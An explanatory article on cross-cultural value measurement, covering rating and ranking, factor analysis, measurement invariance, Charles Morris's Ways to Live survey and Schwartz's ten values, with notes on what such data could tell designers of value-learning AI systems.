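# Measuring human values across cultures, and whether the results can say whose values an AI system should serve

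## How a questionnaire turns values into numbers

Value measurement is the attempt to express in numbers what people consider good or important, so that researchers can compare individuals, groups and countries. Researchers usually use a value scale, a set of statements that people rate or rank, and convert the answers into scores for how much each person values something. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published an early value scale, the Study of Values, in 1931. It was the standard instrument for about thirty years, according to Pack's 1973 master's thesis, *The Measurement of Values*. Researchers have since used the method in national surveys, and the larger surveys repeat the same value questions in dozens of countries every few years.

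These data might help the designers of an AI system find out which human values it should serve. Value learning means building an AI system that infers what to pursue from evidence about people's values, such as their choices or ratings. Questionnaire answers would be one form of such evidence, and a cheap one, because large surveys have already collected many of them. The quality of this evidence depends on what "values" means and how answers are turned into scores.

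### Conceived, operative and object values

The philosopher Charles Morris distinguished three kinds of value in 1956, and most value questionnaires measure the kind he called conceived values. Suppose a woman's friend describes a life with an hour of exercise every morning, and she says she would prefer it to her own. Her answer expresses a conceived value, a preference for something that another person has described to her. She stays in bed most mornings, which points to an operative value, what she tends to choose. The third kind, object value, is what is preferable or desirable even if nobody prefers it or thinks it preferable. Here it concerns whether the exercise would be better for her, whatever she says or does.

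*Values*, a two-part encyclopedia entry by Williams and Albert, begins with a different, widely accepted definition, which treats values as conceptions of the desirable that influence what people select. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn used it to separate what people desire from what they think they ought to desire. A smoker's craving is not a value in this sense if the smoker wishes it gone. The definition still describes a conceived value, though it may sound close to object value. It concerns somebody's idea of what is desirable, and that idea can be mistaken.

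Williams and Albert list several kinds of evidence about people's values: what people say about themselves, what they choose, and what their society rewards or punishes. They warn that self-reports are neither fully accurate nor complete. They also hold that values are by definition distinct from conduct, because people use values to judge conduct and often fall short of them. On that view, the woman's mornings do not prove her answer false, because she may sincerely hold a standard that she fails to meet. An AI system would wake her at six if it learned only from her answer, but would let her sleep if it learned only from her mornings.

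### Rating and ranking

In a rating, the respondent gives each statement its own number. The European Social Survey, given to representative samples in about 30 countries every two years since 2002, uses ratings. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, studied three of its items meant to measure universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. The interviewer reads out a short portrait of someone who thinks, for example, that everyone should have equal opportunities in life, and the respondent rates how similar she is to that person on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". She can give all three portraits the same answer.

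A ranking prevents people from rating every value as equally important. In the Rokeach Value Survey, which the psychologist Milton Rokeach devised, people rank values such as equality, freedom and a comfortable life by importance. Similarly, in one part of the Study of Values, respondents divide three points between two answers, so giving more points to one leaves fewer for the other.

Suppose Ana rates comfort 6, freedom 5 and honesty 4, while Ben rates honesty 3, freedom 2 and comfort 1. By their ratings, Ana values honesty more than Ben does. If they rank the same values, honesty comes last for Ana and first for Ben. Ranks are ipsative scores, meaning they show only where a value stands relative to the same person's other values. They show that honesty stands higher among Ben's values than among Ana's, but not who values honesty more. Pack points out that when one group scores above another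 on the religious value in the Study of Values, the difference may likewise not exist, because a person can score high on one value only by scoring lower on others.

Ranking also distorts the correlations between values. The ranks of *k* values always add up to the same total, so ranking one value higher means ranking another lower. If all the values vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/(*k* − 1). For four values that is −0.33, even if people rank them at random. Pack, following the psychologist L. E. Hicks, concludes that it is pointless to search such scores for underlying dimensions, since the dimensions would come from the scoring procedure. Pack therefore altered the Rokeach survey and another forced-choice questionnaire to make them less ipsative before analysing them.

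Rankings still come closer than ratings to the choices people face in life, where, as Williams and Albert observe, they cannot have everything they want at once. A respondent who is rating values can call them all very important, but one who is ranking them has to choose. Ratings let one value score higher without pushing another down, but treating Ana's 4 as higher than Ben's 3 assumes that they use the numbers in the same way.

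### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable when it is consistent. People who answer again a month later should score about the same (retest reliability), and answers to items that measure one thing should correlate with each other (internal consistency). A common formula for the internal consistency of *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where 1 would be perfect. Zercher and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 among the three universalism items, which gives 0.56 to 0.67, below the 0.7 that researchers commonly want. A score is valid when it measures the value it is named after. A scale for honesty could give the same scores every time and still measure only the wish to look honest. Psychologists therefore check whether different measures of the same thing correlate (convergent validity) and whether measures of different things do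 not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity).

Researchers dispute how much weight each check deserves. Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes judged many personality measures invalid after examining their structure and how they performed across age groups and genders. *Hidden invalidity of personality measures*, a 2019 post on the blog Replication Index, rejects that verdict because it leaves out convergent and discriminant validity. Measures of values face a deeper doubt about whether values are one thing at all. No statistic can establish that a scale measures "values" if researchers do not agree on what values are, and the sociological article *On the Other Side of Values* finds the concept incoherent as sociologists use it and proposes to replace it.

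### Factor analysis

Questionnaires can have dozens of items, and researchers usually want to summarize the answers. Factor analysis does this by identifying items whose answers rise and fall together. A factor is an unobserved dimension that the analyst infers from such a pattern, and a loading is a number that measures how strongly an item is tied to the factor.

In an invented example, four items concern helping neighbours (1), caring for the sick (2), getting rich (3) and being admired (4). Items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.6, as do items 3 and 4, and every other pair correlates at 0.1. After standardisation each item has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The analyst looks for weighted combinations of the items that account for as much of this variance as possible. The amount each combination accounts for is its eigenvalue.

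Weighting all four items equally gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8. Setting items 1 and 2 against items 3 and 4 gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4. The difference between items 1 and 2 gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, as does the difference between items 3 and 4. The first two combinations account for 3.2 of the 4 units of variance, or 80%. A common rule of thumb is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which here means keeping these two and dropping the rest.

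An item's loading on an equally weighted combination is the square root of a quarter of the eigenvalue. This gives the two unrotated columns below: a general factor, on which every item loads positively, and a contrast between the pairs. The analyst may then rotate the two axes by 45 degrees to get the other two columns.

| Item | Unrotated: general | Unrotated: contrast | Rotated: care | Rotated: success |
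|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Helping neighbours | 0.671 | 0.592 | 0.893 | 0.056 |
| 2. Caring for the sick | 0.671 | 0.592 | 0.893 | 0.056 |
| 3. Getting rich | 0.671 | −0.592 | 0.056 | 0.893 |
| 4. Being admired | 0.671 | −0.592 | 0.056 | 0.893 |
| Variance carried | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Both versions fit the data equally well. Multiplying two items' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives an estimate of their correlation. In both versions, the estimate is 0.10 for items 1 and 3 and 0.80 for items 1 and 2. The second estimate is higher than the true 0.6 because this simple method (principal components) is designed to account for all of an item's variance, including error. The factors can also be allowed to correlate. With a correlation of 0.125 between care and success, each item loads 0.894 on its own factor and exactly zero on the other, and the fit is again the same.

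So the analyst chooses how to describe the data. Varimax, a very common rotation, favours loadings that are either large or near zero, which makes the table easier to read but is not evidence that minds are organised that way. In these data, people who rate care highly also rate success slightly higher than average. But someone who saw only the contrast between care and success might report that they are opposite ends of one dimension, and a designer might conclude that a system must trade one against the other.

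The choice of items matters as much as the choice of axes. Pack gave 208 college students in Vancouver five value questionnaires, containing 67 measures in total, and reduced the answers to eleven varimax factors, which accounted for 62% of the variance. The factors were hard to interpret. Measures that seemed to cover the same value grouped more with the rest of their own questionnaire than with each other, which Pack called battery variance. Pack also compared all ten pairs of questionnaires and found little overlap. Both results show a failure of convergent validity, but the sample was small, with about three students per measure, and Pack asked for replication before anyone drew firm conclusions. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the factors from any one questionnaire as the basic dimensions of human value.

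### Measurement invariance

Everything so far could happen within one country. Comparing countries adds the risk that an item works differently in each. Williams and Albert give the example of the Navajo word *hozoni*, which covers what English divides into aesthetic, practical, spiritual, hedonic and ethical value, and they note that "knowledge" may mean revealed doctrine in one culture and modern science in another. Measurement invariance is the condition that an item relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Statisticians state it with a simple model of an answer:

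x = τ + λξ + error

Here x is the answer a person gives and ξ (xi) is the strength of the underlying value, which nobody observes. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer changes when ξ changes by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when ξ is zero.

Suppose two countries hold a value equally strongly, with an underlying mean of 3 and a loading of 0.8 in both. The intercept is 1.0 in country A and 1.5 in country B, perhaps because the translated item sounds more agreeable in B. The errors average out, so country A's mean answer is 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, and country B's is 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9. A ranking by mean answer would put B half a point ahead, but that gap comes entirely from the difference in intercepts.

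Researchers test for invariance at three levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

Configural invariance requires that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. It shows only that the answers have a similar structure. If even this fails, scale scores cannot be compared, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an evaluation of a health questionnaire.

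Metric invariance requires equal loadings as well. A one-unit difference in the underlying value then produces the same difference in answers everywhere, so researchers can compare relationships, such as whether universalism rises more steeply with age in one country than in another. Countries A and B meet this condition. If older people exceed younger people by one unit of the underlying value in both countries, their answers differ by 0.8 in both. If the loading in B were 0.4, the same gap would produce a difference of only 0.4 in B's answers, and age would seem to matter half as much there.

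Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers can validly compare country means only when it holds. It does not hold between countries A and B. Ranking countries by how much their people value something requires scalar invariance, as would adjusting an AI system to national averages.

To run the test, the analyst fits the model with the loadings or intercepts free to differ, then forces them to be equal and checks how much worse the model fits. Zercher and colleagues describe one convention for samples above 300, under which the model fails if the comparative fit index (where 1 is perfect) falls by more than 0.01 and a second index also worsens. Full equality is rare, so many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which at least two items per value have equal loadings and intercepts.

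A questionnaire can pass the test and still show a false difference between countries, because the test only compares items with one another. Suppose that every item in country B has a loading of 0.8 and is scored half a point too high. Since 0.5 + 0.8ξ equals 0.8(ξ + 0.625), the data look exactly as they would if people in B held the value 0.625 units more strongly. All the items shift by the same amount, so the test detects no problem and the false difference goes into the results. This could happen if people in B have a response style, which is a habit of using the scale in a particular way whatever the item's content, such as agreeing with everything.

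Zercher and colleagues tested invariance in 15 countries over six rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2012, which gave them 90 groups and 173,071 respondents. Metric invariance held throughout. Partial scalar invariance held in only 37 of the 90 groups, and it failed in Switzerland and Denmark in every round because two of the three universalism items had deviant intercepts there. A more lenient method, which allows small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality, raised the number to 73. Its fit was marginal, with a fit statistic of 0.052, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05 and far from the 0.5 that marks a good fit. The choice of method also changed the conclusions. In Poland, universalism rose considerably between 2002 and 2012 in the raw scores but did not rise at all under the lenient method.

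Some researchers think that tests of measurement invariance do more harm than good. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, call the problem overstated and argue that much of it comes from arithmetic rather than from people understanding the items differently. If nearly everyone in a country picks the top of a six-point scale, the answers vary little, and correlations among items can shrink even if everyone read the questions the same way. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of the key arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. The dispute continues in *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), which maintains that invariance is rarely an appropriate standard for comparative research in psychology.

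Part of the disagreement is about what a value score is. In the reflective model above, the underlying value causes the answers, so the items should correlate. Welzel and colleagues prefer a formative reading, in which the score is the sum of the items, just as a cost-of-living index is the sum of rent, food and fuel whether or not these rise together. Meuleman and colleagues dispute that value measurement works this way. If the formative reading is right, differences in how the items correlate matter much less. The intercepts still matter, because if people in one country answer half a point too high on every item, their average will be half a point too high under either reading.

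## Charles Morris's study of thirteen ways to live

Charles Morris, the philosopher who distinguished conceived, operative and object values, also ran an early international survey of conceived values. From 1948 he asked college students in Asia, Europe and North America how closely each of thirteen ways of living matched their own ideal. He concluded that East and West were moving towards a single ideal. If that were true, the designer of an AI system meant to serve people everywhere would have far less disagreement to resolve.

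### From three attitudes to thirteen Ways

The survey grew out of Morris's 1942 book *Paths of Life: Preface to a World Religion*. According to *7.9 Variety of values. A two-way hierarchy of moral judgment*, an undated web page about temperament, Morris distinguished three components of personality at the time. The Dionysian component is the tendency to give way to the desires of the moment and enjoy them, the Promethean is the tendency to remake the world, and the Buddhistic is the tendency to seek inner peace by holding desires in check. Morris thought that their relative strength varies between people, cultures, religions and philosophies.

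For the survey, Morris used three attitudes to the world: dependence (yielding to it), dominance (trying to control it) and detachment (stepping back from it). They closely match the earlier components. In *Man's Aspiration Similar Everywhere Soc. Rel. Lecturer Finds in Survey*, a 1952 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Rivkin quotes Morris as saying that there are no alternatives to these attitudes, though they take many forms and combine in innumerable ways. The survey could not test that claim, because Morris based all the descriptions on the three attitudes, so a student with a fourth attitude had no description to choose.

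The questionnaire, called Ways to Live, consists of thirteen paragraphs, and students rate each paragraph on a seven-point scale. Pack, whose thesis reprints the paragraphs, also gives short labels for them. In brief, they describe these lives:

| Way | The life described |
|---|---|
| 1 | Preserving the best that society has attained, with refinement, moderation and restraint |
| 2 | Self-sufficiency, reflection and meditation |
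| 3 | Sympathy and concern for others, with restraint of oneself |
| 4 | Abandonment to sensuous enjoyment |
| 5 | Energetic group action towards common goals |
| 6 | Progress through realistic solutions to problems |
| 7 | Integration of diversity, combining dependence, dominance and detachment |
| 8 | Carefree, wholesome enjoyment of simple comforts |
| 9 | Quiet receptivity to nature and experience |
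| 10 | Dignified self-control |
| 11 | Retreat from the world to contemplate a rich inner life |
| 12 | Outward, energetic physical action |
| 13 | Humble obedience to cosmic purposes, letting oneself be used |

Morris asked about whole ways of living, each of which combines several values, while most value questionnaires ask about one value at a time, such as honesty or freedom. His approach resembles the choices people face, because nobody can live by sympathy alone, but it also makes ratings harder to interpret. Way 3, for example, joins concern for others to self-restraint. A student who loves the first and dislikes the second might give it a 4, and so might a student who has no strong feelings about either.

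### The students and the scale

Morris collected his data with support from UNESCO, and his main samples were male college students. The published lists of countries differ. Rivkin names nine: the United States (including about 100 students from Harvard), Norway, Canada, England, Italy, Pakistan, China, India and Japan. The statistical analysis that Morris and the psychologist Lyle Jones published in 1955 used five student samples, and Morris's 1956 book, *Varieties of Human Value*, gives yet another list. A result from one of these publications may therefore not hold for every country named in another.

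On the seven-point scale, the step from 4 to 5 may represent a larger increase in liking than the step from 5 to 6, and students in different countries may space the numbers differently. Morris and Jones therefore constructed a common rating scale for their five samples. Psychologists have a standard method for such problems, called successive intervals, which estimates the spacing from how the ratings are distributed.

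Suppose that liking for Way 8 follows a normal curve among the students of one country. If 16% rate it 3 or lower, 50% rate it 4 or lower and 84% rate it 5 or lower, then the upper limits of these three ratings lie one standard deviation below the mean, at the mean and one standard deviation above it. Ratings of 4 and 5 therefore span equal ranges of liking. If instead only 31% rate it 4 or lower and the other percentages stay the same, the limit between 4 and 5 lies half a standard deviation below the mean, and a rating of 5 spans three times the range of a rating of 4. The analyst repeats this for the other Ways and averages the results.

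Putting several countries on one scale also assumes that their students share a response style. If Indian students tend to rate every Way higher, the order of the Ways within India stays the same, but comparisons with other countries become misleading. It is therefore safer to conclude that a Way ranks near the top in one country than that one country likes it more than another does. Tests of measurement invariance cannot determine whether ratings of a single Way are comparable, because each Way has only one paragraph.

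The answers were fairly stable. Morris and Jones had American students rate the Ways twice, three weeks apart, and Pack reports retest correlations between 0.67 and 0.93.

### Five factors

Morris and Jones also computed separate factor solutions for the American and Indian students and compared them, which let them check whether the same Ways go together in both countries. Even perfect agreement would not show that the intercepts were equal, so comparisons of the countries' averages would remain in doubt.

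Morris called the resulting factors value dimensions. There are five, and Pack lists the Ways that load most strongly on each:

- Factor A, social restraint and self-control: Way 1 (0.51) and Way 10 (0.41), against Way 4 (−0.44).
- Factor B, enjoyment and progress in action: Way 12 (0.58), Way 5 (0.34) and Way 6 (0.30), against Way 2 (−0.28).
- Factor C, withdrawal and self-sufficiency: Way 11 (0.54) and Way 2 (0.50), against Way 5 (−0.36).
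- Factor D, receptivity and sympathetic concern: Way 13 (0.51) and Way 9 (0.47), together with Way 3. No Way has a high negative loading.
- Factor E, self-indulgence or sensuous enjoyment: Way 8, together with Way 4 (0.38), against Way 13 (−0.27) and Way 10 (−0.25).

A student who scores high on factor A tends to rate the preservation of society's best (Way 1) and dignified self-control (Way 10) above average, and sensuous abandonment (Way 4) below average. A student who scores low is drawn to enjoyment without restraint or social responsibility. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in ratings that the factor accounts for. This is 26% for Way 1, 17% for Way 10 and 19% for Way 4, so most of the variation in these ratings has other sources. Multiplying the loadings of Ways 1 and 4 gives −0.22, the correlation between them that factor A alone would produce. This correlation is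 weak enough that many students who like Way 1 will also like Way 4, so the factor describes a mild tendency across the group and predicts little about any one student.

The five factors only partly match Morris's three original attitudes. Factor B looks like dominance and factor C like detachment, but dependence has no single counterpart, and the contrast between Ways 10 and 4 appears in both factor A and factor E. Way 7 is also missing from all five lists, although Morris's main conclusion depends on it. One possible reason is that its popularity left its ratings little room to vary. Another is that it combines all three attitudes, so it should appeal a little to students at either end of most factors.

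Morris compared his factors with the six values in the Study of Values and found that none of them matched. He thought this was because the Ways measured conceived values, while the Study of Values measured operative ones, as people express them in social roles such as an occupation. Pack objects that Morris gave no evidence for this difference. The objection is fair, because the Study of Values also consists of answers on paper. The mismatch could also mean that at least one of the questionnaires measures values badly.

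### What students in different countries preferred

Every Way was the first choice of some students in every culture, and students in each culture liked several of the Ways. But some preferences were stronger in certain countries. According to Rivkin's account of Morris's results, Indian students leaned towards preserving the best that humanity has attained (Way 1). Japanese students leaned towards sympathetic concern for others (Way 3) and stoical self-control (Way 10). Chinese students favoured group action for social goals (Way 5) and letting oneself be an instrument of the great powers at work in the world (Way 13). American students favoured the integration of diversity (Way 7), which was also among the top choices everywhere else.

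These results are compatible, because the Way that sets a country apart need not be the one its students like best. If Indian students gave Way 7 an average of 5.6 and Way 1 an average of 5.5, while American students gave them 5.8 and 4.2, Way 1 would be the distinctively Indian preference even though Way 7 came first in both countries. The two countries would seem further apart than they are to someone who saw only the distinctive preferences, but comparing only the favourites would miss the 1.3-point difference in their ratings of Way 1.

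Differences in how students understood the wording could also explain some of the national preferences. A student in one country might take the "great powers" of Way 13 to mean God, while a student in another might think of history or the nation. Their equal ratings would then express different values. A preference for Way 13 in China shows that Chinese students liked the paragraph as they understood it, but a researcher would need other evidence to know what they took it to mean.

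Every Way was the first choice of some students in every culture, but this could happen even if students in different countries mostly wanted very different lives. If only 1% of a country's students prefer a certain Way, a sample of 500 will still include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. How many students chose each Way therefore matters much more than whether any did.

### The argument for "integral man"

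Morris concluded from the popularity of Way 7 that the traditional contrast between East and West does not hold in the life ideals that students choose. He saw a strong common demand for a rich inner life with room for dependence, dominance and detachment. He attributed the differences between nations to their separate histories, not to different basic beliefs. He also thought these differences were shrinking, because the East was adopting Western technology and much Western ideology, while people in the West were beginning to protest against their own one-sided specialisation. He called the ideal that both were converging on "integral man".

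Morris told Rivkin that the work could serve only as a pilot study and that for the moment its methods mattered more than its results. Yet he also said that the study had proven the convergence, and that nations should take note of it before taking any drastic step.

A single round of ratings cannot show whether values in different countries are converging. A researcher would have to put the same questions to comparable students in several countries at least twice and see whether the differences between countries had narrowed. Morris did return to American students, and in 1971 he published a comparison of their conceptions of the good life in 1950 and 1970, but data from one country cannot show whether countries are converging. His claim that the differences were decreasing around 1950 came from his reading of world history. The ratings from that time are equally consistent with differences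 that were shrinking, stable or growing.

Surveying students probably made the countries look more alike. Few people attended university around 1950, especially in India, China and Pakistan. Students had often studied similar subjects and met Western ideas, so they don't represent farmers, labourers or their own parents well. Male students' answers also can't show what women wanted. Morris himself limited his statement about East and West to the college students of his day, but the talk of integral man leaves out that limit.

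A more serious problem is that Way 7 describes a mixture, and a mixture can be popular without being anybody's ideal. Suppose three students rate lives of dependence, dominance and detachment. Each gives a different life a 7 and the other two a 3. If they rate a mixture of the three at the average of its parts, 4.33, it is the second choice of all three. If each student adds a point because the mixture rules nothing out, it also has the highest average, 5.33 against 4.33 for each of the pure lives, even though each student still prefers a different pure life.

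This explanation doesn't cover everything, since a large proportion of the American students put Way 7 at the centre of their ideal, but it fits the other countries well, where Way 7 was one of several popular Ways. A designer who treated the wide liking for Way 7 as an instruction would also have trouble following it. An AI system that helps someone live an integrated life must still decide whether to encourage her to take a demanding job or to withdraw for a year of reflection. People can all approve of combining action and reflection while disagreeing about nearly every such decision.

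Morris's hopes may also have shaped the questionnaire. The subtitle of his 1942 book suggests that he was looking for a shared ideal years before he collected these ratings, and Rivkin says the survey aimed to discover an underlying similarity between cultures. Morris wrote the options himself and included all three of his attitudes in one of them. This doesn't make the students' answers false, but the phrase "dependence, dominance and detachment" came from Morris, and a researcher with other categories might have found a different common ideal in the same students.

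Morris offered one piece of evidence from outside the questionnaire, about physique. Rivkin reports Morris's claim that people with similar bodies have essentially the same desires and outlook in different nations. Morris used somatotypes, which classify bodies as round, muscular or thin, and which psychologists have since largely abandoned as a guide to temperament. *7.9 Variety of values* describes a significant correlation, in more than 300 people, between round bodies and dependence, muscular bodies and dominance, and thin bodies and detachment. But with 300 people, a correlation of only about 0.11 is statistically significant, and it would explain little more than 1% of the variation. Even a strong link would be evidence against a single ideal within any country, since every country has people with different body types.

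Finally, the ratings measure ideals. A student can admire dignified self-control and show little of it, and Morris accepted that his questionnaire measured only conceived values. His claim that nations were working towards integral man is about what people and governments do, so he needed evidence of conduct to support it. He also needed an argument that people ought to pursue the popular ideal, because that is a question about object values, which no rating can answer by itself.

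### Later checks on the Ways

In the mid-1960s, Butt and Signori gave Morris's questionnaire to students at the University of British Columbia. Pack reports that they found factors similar to Morris's, although they used different techniques of factor analysis. This supports Morris's factors, because a pattern that appears under several techniques is less likely to come from the analyst's choices. In 1961, Osgood, Ware and Morris had American students describe what the Ways connoted to them, and found that preferences among the Ways were also stable. Both results come from North American students, so they support the factors for similar people but add no evidence about the comparison with Asia.

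Kilby's *Values of Indian, American, and Japanese university students* covers three of Morris's countries again, using a revised questionnaire of 32 value statements called Ways to Live III. Kilby found that answers were highly consistent when students repeated the questionnaire and when he compared samples. He also asked how the values that people experience as their own relate to the values implicit in their culture. Morris's ratings cannot separate the two. A Japanese student might rate self-control highly because he wants to live that way or because he knows that people around him respect it, and in either case he could give the same answer every month. High consistency therefore does not show which of the two a questionnaire measures.

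Pack's own results are less favourable. His Vancouver students attended an open-admission college and were aged 17 to 35, so they were more varied than a Harvard sample. When Pack analysed the thirteen Ways alone, he kept three factors where Morris had five. He named his three effacing self-concern, social activism, and experiential variety or adventure. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them, so this result does not refute Morris, but it makes it hard to treat exactly five dimensions as a fact about human values.

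The greater difficulty is the battery variance in his combined analysis, where seven of the eleven factors largely followed a single questionnaire. One of the seven consisted only of eight Ways. In Morris's solution, Ways 1, 4 and 10 mark factor A, Ways 2 and 11 mark factor C, and Ways 3, 9 and 13 mark factor D, so the combined analysis merged three dimensions that Morris had kept apart. This is partly to be expected, because when 67 measures share eleven factors, fewer factors remain to describe differences among the Ways.

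That does not explain why the Ways did not load on the same factors as measures that seem to share their content. The values "helpful", "loving" and "forgiving" from Rokeach's survey all loaded on a factor that Pack called poised concern for others, but Way 3, the life of sympathy, did not. Three of the questionnaires measured some form of independence, but no factor included all three measures. Pack had expected the factors to partly reflect differences in measurement method, but questionnaires that used the same method also loaded on separate factors, and he could not explain why.

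Pack also calculated how much of the variance in each questionnaire the others could predict. Each of the other four predicted between 7% and 14% of the variance in the Ways, and the Ways predicted between 11% and 17% of the variance in each of them. As a rule of thumb, Pack wanted at least 40% before treating one questionnaire as a substitute for another. The low figures could mean that the questionnaires cover different parts of a very large range of values, or that some of them do not measure values well. Pack assumed that they were valid and accepted the first explanation. To test this assumption, he would have needed two or three measures of every value and, by his estimate, up to 2,000 students.

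A few Ways did load on the same factors as outside measures. Way 6, the realistic solution of problems, loaded on a factor made up mostly of practical-mindedness, orderliness and achievement from a questionnaire by Gordon. Way 4 loaded at −0.39 on a factor for kindness, self-control and loyalty, and it similarly loads negatively on restraint, Morris's factor A. Way 8, the enjoyment of simple comforts, loaded at 0.59 on a factor for pleasure, along with Rokeach's "pleasure" and "a comfortable life".

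Way 5 also loaded on the pleasure factor, at 0.48. Morris had described the Chinese preference for this Way as identification with the group for the sake of social goals. In Vancouver, students who liked it also tended to like pleasure and comfort. The text of Way 5 describes both an energetic life among other people and a common cause, so students in the two countries may have responded to different parts of it.

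Something similar may have happened with Way 7. In Pack's combined analysis, it loaded at −0.48 on a factor he called philosophic repose and dynamism. Energetic action (Way 12, −0.50) and Gordon's measure of variety (−0.35) also loaded negatively, while Rokeach's "wisdom" (0.51) and a measure of honesty (0.38) loaded positively. Students who liked Way 7, the integration of diversity, thus tended to like activity and variety and to rate wisdom lower. Morris had interpreted a high rating for Way 7 as a wish for balance, with a place for detachment, but these students may simply have wanted an eventful life.

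## Schwartz's ten basic values

While Morris asked students to rate whole ways of life, Milton Rokeach asked about single values. In his Value Survey, developed by the early 1970s, respondents rank the values in two separate lists of 18. The first contains terminal values, or end states such as freedom, a comfortable life and a world at peace. The second contains instrumental values, or ways of behaving, such as being honest, obedient or helpful.

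Later researchers extracted factors from these 36 values but did not agree on a small, stable set. Schwartz (1994) recalls in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* that Rokeach had thought such a reduction unlikely. The survey's design partly explains the lack of agreement. Rokeach deliberately chose values that differed in meaning and correlated weakly, so there were few strong correlations from which to form factors. Ranking also added the artificial negative correlations described earlier, although with 18 values these average only about −0.06.

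### Values in a circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Wolfgang Bilsky started from Rokeach's survey, according to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. They proposed that values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Earlier researchers had mostly treated their value dimensions as independent of each other.

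Schwartz justifies the circle by what happens when people act on their values. People who pursue personal success often neglect others who need their help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Following inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead to behaviour that a person's close group approves of.

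Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in life. He derived ten of them from three requirements that he thinks every society must meet: people's biological needs, coordinated interaction, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

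| Value | Goal | Example items | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Successful, ambitious | Self-enhancement |
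| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Social order, national security | Conservation |
| Tradition | Acceptance of inherited customs and ideas | Humble, devout | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Politeness, obedient | Conservation |
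| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Helpful, honest | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice | Self-transcendence |

In Schwartz's circle of values, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition further from the centre. Dividing the circle into ten values is a matter of convenience. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, compare the values to the colour circle, which people can divide into more or fewer named colours.

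### From ratings to a map

In Schwartz's original survey, respondents rate 56 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating each list, they choose their most and least important values, which fixes both ends of the scale for them. Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings partly because ratings let people reject a value, and one culture may reject a goal that another admires. He also dropped Rokeach's distinction between terminal and instrumental values. In a study he cites, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both ways, and the two sets of ratings were virtually the same.

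Some people rate nearly everything as important, so more than 80% of the correlations among the 56 items are typically positive. To correct for this, analysts often centre the ratings by subtracting each person's mean rating from each of their ratings. In the earlier example, Ana rated comfort 6, freedom 5 and honesty 4, so her centred scores are 1, 0 and −1. Ben rated honesty 3, freedom 2 and comfort 1, so his are also 1, 0 and −1, in that order. Ben now scores two points above Ana on honesty, although his original rating was one point below hers. Centred scores are ipsative, like ranks, because each person's scores add up to zero.

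*Rethinking vegetarianism*, a study of the values of vegetarians and other people, describes centring as established practice for removing response bias. But critics have shown that a person's average rating also carries real information, as Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) acknowledge in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*. Ana may care more than Ben about most things, and centring removes that difference. Witte and colleagues still centre their data because they agree with Schwartz that the trade-offs between a person's values matter most.

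Centring can also make values look more opposed than the raw answers do. In the invented example used earlier to explain factor analysis, the two items about care correlated at 0.6, as did the two about success, while care and success correlated at 0.1. Centring those answers lowers the correlation within each pair to 0.27 and changes the correlation between care and success to −0.64. The shift is smaller in a longer questionnaire, but it also occurs in real data. Schwartz reports that universalism and security are weakly positively correlated in raw ratings but negatively correlated after a correction of this kind. People who rate universalism highly therefore tend to give security a lower place among their values without dismissing it.

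A technique called smallest space analysis then turns the correlations into a map, with each item as a point. The more strongly two items correlate, the closer together they are. The analysis uses only the order of the correlations, so the map does not depend on centring. In the invented example, the two care items are closer to each other than to the success items whether or not the analyst centres the answers.

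Finally, Schwartz checked whether the items fell where his theory predicted. He drew boundaries around groups of points and accepted a region as a value if he had linked at least 70% of its items to that value in advance. He then counted how many swaps of neighbouring regions it would take to match the order of the theoretical circle. He had some freedom in drawing the boundaries, since he knew which regions he was looking for. As a safeguard, at least two judges also searched each map for meaningful regions that the theory had not predicted.

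### The evidence from 97 samples

By 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators had surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Teachers made up 41 of the samples and university students 42. All ten values formed separate regions in only 29% of the samples. In another 39%, eight were separate and two were mixed. The success rate rises to 84% if a mixture of two neighbouring values also counts as a success, as it may in a theory that treats values as a continuum.

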